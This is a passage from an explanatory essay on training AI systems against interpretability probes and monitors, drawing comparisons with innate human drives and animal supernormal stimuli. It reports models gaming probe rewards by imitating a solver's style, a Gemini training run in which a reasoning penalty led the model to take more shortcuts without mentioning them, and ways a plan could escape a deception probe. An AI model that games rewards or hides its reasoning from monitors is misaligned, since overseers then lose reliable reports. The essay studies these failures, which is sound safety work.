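The result is encouraging, but the optimization pressure was mild. Training lasted 360 steps, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising at the end, so the run may have stopped well before a peak like the one Gao and colleagues found in language reward models. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization could make evading the probe easier than learning the behavior. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent mistake it made would count as progress, although the researchers checked samples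 by hand.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication by early December 2026. The closest later experiment had a much worse outcome.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) had a language model with half a billion parameters combine a few numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A short program can check the answers exactly. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning scored a random correct attempt higher than a random incorrect one 98 percent of the time.

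| Use of the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 16 finished attempts | Accuracy rose from 55 to 67% |
| Only reward, starting from a model already trained with the checking program | Probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99; accuracy fell from 57 to 32% |
| Only reward, starting from an earlier version | Probe score rose from 0.47 to 0.99; accuracy fell from 30 to 17% |
| Reward multiplied by the checking program's score | Accuracy of 61%, compared with 58% for the program's score alone |

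The 3-point gain in the last row may be chance. More importantly, accuracy didn't collapse here, because a wrong answer could receive a reward of at most 0.1, regardless of its probe score. A harm detector's score can't be multiplied by the result of an exact checking program in the same way, because the detector is only needed where no such program exists.

The policy had learned to write in the style of a good solver. In the data used to train the probe, correct answers tended to have orderly reasoning, so the probe partly detected that style. Before probe training, 15 percent of attempts contained at least three stock features such as "step by step" or numbered steps. After the run that started from the earlier version, every attempt did. When this policy was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

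RLFR's model was 24 times larger than the one in this experiment, and its reward included two judgments besides the probe's. Yeung and Ramaswamy also updated the copy of the model that their probe read to match the latest policy in every round, whereas Prasad and colleagues kept theirs frozen. Freezing the copy might not have helped Yeung and Ramaswamy, though, because the exploit was visible in the text. They suggest training the probe on solutions rewritten in neutral prose, so that style no longer predicts correctness, but they didn't test this.

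### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labeled examples of a concept that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a layer represents many more quantities than it has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several quantities. The autoencoder translates the layer's activations h into a longer list f, called a code, in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the code. A common version of the training minimizes

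‖h − ĥ‖² + c × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version and the f's are the nonnegative entries of the code. The first term penalizes rebuilding errors. The second, weighted by a constant c, penalizes codes with many large entries.

Suppose a layer of a robot policy has only two numbers but represents three quantities: "gripper closing" along (1, 0), "cup nearby" along (0, 1), and "arm lifting" along (0.71, 0.71). The layer outputs (1.42, 1.42). This could represent 1.42 units each of closing and cup, for a total of 2.84, or 2 units of lifting. Both codes rebuild the activations perfectly, but the autoencoder is trained to produce the second because its total is smaller. Each entry of the code is called a feature, and researchers name it after the situations in which it is active.

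A feature that is active whenever the arm lifts may be correlated with lifting without causing it. Researchers test whether the policy uses the feature by steering, which means holding it at a high value while the policy runs and checking whether the behavior changes.

Feature names may also be less meaningful than they look. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variance. On activations from real models, autoencoders with partly random features scored as well on interpretability as fully trained ones.

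Features can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* rewarded a language model for features found in plainly formatted questions and answers. When training used a chat format instead, the feature reward stayed negative for 200 steps.

### A robot feature that rose without helping

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a negative result from 2026 with Octo-Base, a robot policy, in a simulator. The features of the policy's sparse autoencoder looked promising as a reward because they varied with the task and its phase, distinguished between possible actions in a given state, and were associated with success in a small pilot.

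The researchers then optimized the features without training anything. They generated several candidates for the robot's next short sequence of actions and chose the one with the highest feature score. The chosen sequences scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, so the features were easy to optimize. To test whether the features were useful, the researchers compared the method's task success with that of two controls. One picked a candidate at random, and the other ranked candidates by random features.

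| How the robot chose its actions | Successes in four starting situations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 4 |
| The researchers' own sampling procedure | 3 |
| Highest feature score | 1 |
| Random candidate | 1 |
| Highest score on random features | 1 |

The robot did not succeed more often with high-scoring candidates than with random ones, which suggests that high feature scores did not improve its actions. It also did no better than the random-feature control, so the researchers' choice of features does not seem to have mattered.

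This result comes from four starting situations, so it is weak evidence about robot features in general. Both controls also scored low, which suggests that switching between candidates may itself have disrupted the robot's movements and hidden a small benefit. Still, the features had passed the checks an engineer would probably run before using them as a reward, and those checks didn't predict whether optimizing the features would help.

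### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning much more easily than activations, and it often reveals that a model is taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

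Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. As it went on, terms related to hacking appeared 61 percent less often in the reasoning, and traits associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

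Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in training, 11 of them silently. If the 26 percent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 by the end. About 46 of those were silent, roughly four times as many as early in training, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved, and counting hacking terms would have made the improvement look large.

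In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The increase in shortcuts could have another cause, since models often find more of them as training continues. The size of the effect may also vary between developers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

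In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes the general argument that penalties from an imperfect monitor can favor violations the monitor doesn't detect.

Reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty targets cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but wrote as if they were solving the problem. If the original model rarely discussed cheating openly, the penalty may have discouraged the trained models from doing so.

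### The debate over training on internal features

Some alignment researchers call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* explains their reasoning by comparing the process to natural selection. Training for ability keeps producing new bad habits, and training against a detector removes the ones the detector catches. Over many rounds, the habits that survive are those the detector misses.

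In a hypothetical example, each round of training produces ten bad habits, and a probe detects nine of them. After 20 rounds, a developer who only monitors the probe has a model with 200 bad habits and 180 warnings, while one who trains against it has a model with 20 bad habits and no warnings. The second model behaves better, but its developer sees no reason to stop training. Which approach is safer depends on how harmful the 20 habits are and whether the first developer would act on the warnings.

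Under the post's proposal, developers could use the technique if they ran safety evaluations on the version from before this training, trusted the new version no more than the old one, and made the old version as widely available as the new one. These conditions preserve a model that developers can still examine with the interpretability tools, but they don't show what the new training changed.

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (Nanda, 2026) defends such research, including Goodfire's. One critic replied that the objection was specifically to a plan to help leading AI companies train on internals for money, and wanted interpretability tools to remain "our held-out test set for alignment". Nanda answered that he would be surprised if that were Goodfire's plan and that it seemed like a bad one. The two sides partly agree, since both distinguish experiments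 from the training of the most capable models.

Researchers still disagree about whether a good design can keep the detector accurate. Prasad and colleagues use a frozen copy and extra rewards for natural text, and expect the method to work as long as learning the behavior is easier than fooling the probe. Byrnes has defended a version in which the reward updates a system's goals but not the beliefs that the detector reads. Critics reply that selection will shift to parts of the model that nobody understands, so a design that blocks known exploits may give false confidence.

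Probes seem to help least where other checks are good. In the small arithmetic experiment in *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the shortcuts were mostly obvious, and the subtle ones a probe might have caught appeared too rarely for training to reinforce them. Probes could help more in tasks without an exact check, such as recognizing harm, but developers would also find it hardest there to notice that a probe had stopped working.

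A developer could use some probes as the reward in training and keep others only for testing. RLFR came close to this, because its alarm probes never supplied the reward. But the same grader labeled the training data for both sets of probes, so both may miss the same false claims. A stronger test would train the held-out probes on labels from another source and run the optimization for much longer than 360 steps.

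Engineers building LeCun's module face the same choice. If they put their only good harm probe into the objective, the planner optimizes against it, and they can't also use it as an independent alarm, because a plan that the probe wrongly scores as harmless will also pass the alarm.

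## Innate human drives that respond to learned beliefs

The human brain combines drives that stay mostly fixed with a world model that keeps learning for a lifetime. Most people still care about their friends' suffering after decades of learning. If evolution could attach a fairly stable drive to a changing world model, engineers might be able to do so too. Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's cost module, has proposed an explanation of how the brain does this.

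### A steering subsystem and a learning subsystem

In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch, meaning its output is useless early in life and improves only with experience. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. It builds the world model and makes plans. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which produce reflexes such as goosebumps and send the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem plays roughly the role of LeCun's intrinsic cost module.

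The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. An expanding dark patch overhead is often a bird of prey, and an innate circuit makes a mouse run from it. Genes can't connect that circuit to the bird-detecting neurons of the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns after birth and no gene specifies which neurons will represent a bird. The superior colliculus, a separate visual area, detects the patch instead.

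Innate circuits can respond to a sweet taste or a scream, but concepts such as debt, soy sauce and a lonely friend exist only in the learned world model, at locations that aren't known in advance. LeCun's module has the same difficulty if a frozen harm detector has to read a latent state that keeps changing.

### How a predictor extends an innate signal

Byrnes's solution is a set of predictors that he calls thought assessors. As Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk, each one learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's signals from whatever is active in the world model. There may be hundreds or thousands of them.

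Take the signal for sugar on the tongue. Let g be 1 when an innate circuit detects sugar and 0 otherwise, and let b be a list of numbers for the concepts active in the world model. In a minimal version, the predictor computes

p = v · b

and then corrects its weights v by comparing the prediction with what happened:

Δv = η (g − p) b

where η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.2 and "cake" is the only active concept, with a value of 1. After one cake the weight on "cake" is 0.2, after two it is 0.36, and after ten it is 0.89. The sight of a cake now produces a strong prediction of sugar, and innate circuits can react to that prediction with saliva or reward before the first bite.

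This arrangement can cope with drift. If further learning changes which neurons represent cake, the predictor makes some mistakes, but tasting cake a few more times corrects them. It resembles the design in which engineers retrain the harm detector along with the encoder, except that innate senses supply new labels throughout life. Evolution fixed the source of the labels and the reactions to them, while the detector for complicated concepts remains trainable. However, the correction works only where an innate signal eventually arrives, and no innate sense detects, for example, that a stranger has lost his job.

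### Compassion for an absent friend

Bad news about a friend hurts even when the listener doesn't see or hear anyone suffering. Byrnes concludes that a belief held in a person's learned world model can itself trigger reward, which is negative in this case.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains the reasoning with the example of a spider. An innate circuit can detect a big spider in view, but not one that a person believes is behind the sofa. If only visible spiders produced negative reward, the person could close their eyes and feel better, and the brain would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. A learned predictor that feeds into the reward signal prevents this, because the belief that a spider is behind the sofa keeps producing real negative reward. Byrnes proposes a similar predictor for thinking about another person. It learns while people are present and continues to respond when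 they are absent.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no specially evolved ability, because it follows naturally from how brains learn to predict reward. On this view, a prediction learned from one's own pain carries over to someone else's. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. Watching someone else's injury doesn't injure the observer, so further learning should remove the carried-over feeling unless something keeps reinforcing it. This is a good reason to expect a dedicated circuit, but we can't tell from everyday compassion alone where in the brain the feeling arises.

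### What neuroscientists have established

Marblestone finds Byrnes's theory promising but "far from validated in its details". The evidence he describes supports some parts much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between expected and actual reward | Well supported |
| The hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types | A 2023 study of the mouse brain |
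| Hypothalamic circuits shape social behavior | Experiments identified circuits involved in loneliness and mating |
| Brains can compute reward from something learned | Songbirds' dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a tutor's song |
| Thought assessors connect human concepts to innate circuits | Conjecture; fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different learning areas |
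| A single innate circuit underlies both compassion and spite | Conjecture; Byrnes describes its neuron groups as hypothesized |
| Reward changes desires without directly changing beliefs | A model that Byrnes calls oversimplified |

The songbird result is the closest evidence for Byrnes's proposal that innate drives can respond to learned beliefs. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how well its own notes match that memory. They respond differently when the bird sings to a mate, so the reward depends on both the situation and the sound. Still, a match between a note and a memorized song is much simpler than a belief about a friend's feelings.

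Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. This division resembles the discredited triune brain theory, in which newer layers evolved on top of a reptilian brain. He rejects that history because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the supposed layers, and his division doesn't depend on it.

### Separate updates for beliefs and desires

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) uses this picture to answer the objection that training a model against a detector that reads its internal features teaches the model to evade the detector. Byrnes accepts the objection for today's language models. He argues that the brain avoids the most direct form of this problem because beliefs and desires occupy different parts of the brain and change in different ways.

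A person can expect rain without wanting it, or want rain without expecting it. Byrnes's simplified model treats desire as a weighted sum of beliefs:

V = w · b

Here b represents the beliefs active in a thought or plan, w the learned desires, and V how good the thought seems. A simple pair of learning rules that fits his description is:

- Desires: Δw = η (r − V) b, where r is the reward
- Beliefs: the world model changes so as to reduce the difference between what it predicted and what the senses then detected

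The reward r appears only in the first rule. An innate circuit can read b and change r, and r then changes w. But no gradient runs from r back to the part of the brain that produces b (Byrnes writes, "The loop doesn't close"), so nothing directly pushes a belief to become undetectable by the circuit.

Suppose a woman hears that her friend is in the hospital. Her belief that the friend is suffering has strength s = 1, and an innate circuit produces a reward of −s. If reward could change the belief directly, in steps of 0.1, s would fall to zero after ten updates. She would feel better because she no longer believed her friend was suffering. If the belief is updated separately from reward, s stays near 1 as long as the evidence supports it, and she could lower s by helping her friend recover, which would change the evidence.

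Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the danger of applying reinforcement learning to perception as well as to planning. After lions maul a traveler, his brain should become less likely to choose plans such as "go to Lion Country". If reinforcement trained his visual cortex in the same way, he would become less likely to see lions.

A language model stores its knowledge and behavior in the same weights, so training on a probe-based reward can also change the activations the probe reads. The frozen copy Prasad and colleagues used prevents this, but it can't learn anything new, whereas the brain's world model learns continuously.

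Nobody has shown how to build the brain's separation into a language model. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, a method that confines an update to chosen weights, so that the probe's reward would change only the weights responsible for desires. The reader added that such weights may not exist, and that creating them could make the model less capable.

### How a plan can still escape the circuit

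On February 13, Byrnes corrected his argument. He imagined a system whose reward depends partly on a probe for deception and whose world model already contains plan A, a deception that triggers the probe, and plan B, a deception that doesn't. Prediction error won't create plan B or favor it, but if the system happens to carry out plan B and earns a good reward, it becomes more likely to repeat that plan.

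For example, suppose the system initially chooses B once in 10,000 decisions, and each success makes B 10 percent more likely. After 73 successes, it chooses B about once in ten decisions. This takes about 110,000 decisions on average, more than half of them to reach the first eight successes. If the starting probability were zero, multiplying it would never raise it.

Separate updating therefore gives real but limited protection. The reward can't directly reshape the world model to produce B, but it can select B from what the world model already contains. Byrnes adds that a plan partway between A and B might earn some reward, so the system could reach B in small steps. A capable world model contains many possible plans, and a strong planner doesn't have to wait for one to occur by accident, so Turner and Baker's problem remains.

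Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what a person looks at. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, because prediction error keeps his beliefs consistent with the evidence he sees. But he can search for news about violent socialists, read the first 50 stories and avoid thinking about how he chose them. His world model then learns normally from a biased sample.

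### Gulls, eggs and beetles

Innate detectors can fail even when no reward has trained the animal to evade them. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reviews experiments showing that innate behavior responds to a few features of a situation, which Tinbergen calls sign stimuli. Robins defending a territory attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Male sticklebacks attacked crude models with red bellies much more intensely than models without red. A male raised alone also reacted to the red belly, so he had not learned the response from other fish.

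A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that triggers a stronger response than the natural one does, and gull chicks are the best experimental example. They peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, which makes the parent regurgitate food. Tinbergen and Perdeck discovered in 1950 that chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the end than at a parent's bill. Ross-Smith (2009) studied this response in a second species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*.

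It is less clear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that it resembled the bill as a crouching chick first sees it, but Ross-Smith found little support for this. Chicks preferred food that was red, thin or striped, so the rod may attract them partly because it looks like food. Their preference for the rod could also be a useless by-product of how their nervous system works. The effect may not hold for all gulls, because in Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, a long, thin bill did not clearly attract the most pecks.

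Retellings also simplified Tinbergen's work on the red spot. According to Acronym Required (2009), a science blog, the biologist Carel ten Cate found that Tinbergen never did the definitive experiment and instead extrapolated from several others. An earlier test that Tinbergen cites still supports the spot's importance. In that test, two chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed gull head with a red patch and 26 times at one with its patch painted yellow.

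The evidence on eggs is weaker for a different reason. Tinbergen reports that gulls will sit on rounded objects of widely varying sizes and colors. New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolaas Tinbergen* adds that greylag geese try to roll golf balls, doorknobs and eggs too large to be their own into the nest. This shows that the birds accept poor imitations. To show that a giant egg is supernormal, an experimenter would have to let the birds choose between it and a normal one.

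The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles. They then set out four bottles, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. As KUNC (2013) recounts, six males mounted the bottles in total and did not leave until the researchers removed them. One stayed while ants bit his genitals. Writing later on the blog Bunyipco (2011), Rentz attributed the attraction to the bottles' color and to small bumps near the base, which resemble features of a female.

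The field test was small and didn't measure whether males prefer a bottle to a real female. Scientific American notes that it is the researchers' hypothesis that the bottles act as "supernormal releasers", and that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles. The males' persistent mounting is good evidence that the bottles fooled them, but weaker evidence that the bottles attracted them more than females would.

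Beer bottles attract beetles by accident, because they happen to have the features that the beetles' detector responds to. A deliberate search for objects that fool the detector would presumably find more.

Experience can make an innate response more selective. Ross-Smith found that newly hatched chicks pecked at a wide range of objects but quickly adjusted to what they encountered. In another experiment Tinbergen describes, a male cichlid fish raised alone courted a silvery ball, whereas males with normal experience courted no model, however realistic. This fits the idea that learning can refine a crude innate signal if the animal has real examples to learn from.

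### Sweeteners and engineered food

Artificial sweeteners fool an innate human detector by activating the receptors for sweet taste while supplying little or no energy. Food companies also search for such effects by varying sweetness, fat, salt and texture, testing the results on tasters, and keeping recipes that sell.

It is harder to show that this search explains overeating. Engineered foods are often cheap, convenient and heavily advertised, and people can eat many of them quickly. Any of these factors could raise consumption even if the foods did not have a supernormal taste. The sweetener example shows that the taste detector can err, but testing the broader claim about modern diets requires experiments that separate taste from other factors.

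Taste is also only one of the body's signals about food. Fullness and nausea can change how appealing a food seems after someone has eaten it. A person who misjudges the welfare of somebody far away gets few comparable signals.

### Avoiding situations that trigger sympathy

In Byrnes's interpretation, people routinely evade their own compassion. Another person's suffering produces negative reward, which people can stop by helping or by looking away. *Social drives 1* also describes people who come to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant or less than a person, or who persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. Byrnes counts indifference to the suffering of slaves as one such failure of compassion.

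In his most contested example, Byrnes suggests that many autistic adults find innate social reactions, such as the arousal caused by eye contact, so strong that they unconsciously learn to avoid triggering them. They may still understand that someone is angry, but the belief no longer produces the quick innate reaction. This would be a case where the world model is accurate but the innate circuit doesn't respond to it. This is Byrnes's own theory, not an established explanation of autism.

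Experiments give firmer support to the general claim that people avoid empathy. *Empathy is hard work* reports 11 studies in which 1,204 participants repeatedly chose between a task that required empathy and one that did not. They tended to avoid the empathy task, and this tendency was associated with finding empathy effortful and unpleasant. The avoidance disappeared when the researchers made people feel more effective at empathizing. Effort may explain much of the result, whereas Byrnes emphasizes the pain of sympathy itself. Zaki's review *Empathy* lists suffering, material costs and competition as reasons to avoid empathy, and good feelings, closeness to others and social approval as reasons to seek it.

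Byrnes also has to explain why people ever attend to a suffering friend. He suggests that they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, that anxiety can keep their attention on the friend against their wishes, and that love and an interest in other people also contribute. If he is right, compassion survives partly because several drives make it hard to suppress.

### Whether human success shows that it can be done

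Humans show that a mind can keep learning and still respond to another's pain, including pain it only infers. This gives engineers some reason for hope, but how far it applies to an AI depends on what protects compassion in people.

One protection is that people search slowly. Someone who considered a new plan every ten seconds for 16 hours would cover 5,760 in a day, while the planner in Tian and colleagues' experiments compared 9,000 action sequences in a single search. The comparison is rough, because people reject many poor options without noticing and a human plan can be far more sophisticated than a sequence of robot movements. In addition, few people spend much time looking for inputs that would make their own compassion respond wrongly. But organizations that search for ways to trigger human drives, such as food companies and slot machine makers, often succeed.

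People also learn from the consequences of their false beliefs. Byrnes observes that few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because anyone who gets it wrong gets wet. They deceive themselves much more readily about politics, where a false belief rarely has immediate personal consequences. A household robot would need similar feedback whenever its harm predictor was wrong. A scream could provide that feedback for a burn, but only after the burn had happened, and many harms don't make anyone scream.

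Other people can also correct us. A man who convinces himself that his neighbor deserves to suffer may face objections from friends, the loss of his reputation or legal action. These checks work because most people have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another. They work less well on a dictator who can choose his advisers, and they might fail on an AI that could outwit or ignore its critics.

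Even with all these protections, human drives do not reliably produce kindness. People are often cruel to enemies and outsiders, and Byrnes notes that some high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well but apparently lack some of the usual social instincts. An exact copy of the human design would include these failures too.

Whether human drives count as a success also depends on whose standard applies. People judge their drives by human values, which those same drives helped to form. If an engineer had designed human drives to produce as many descendants as possible, the engineer would have rewarded sex, and people would then have invented contraception, which keeps the reward but prevents the descendants. Most people regard contraception as a great benefit, but the engineer's objective would have failed. The builder of a fixed objective module is in the engineer's position. The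 module has to produce what its builder intended, and it could fail to do so even if the AI's values were good by the AI's own standard.
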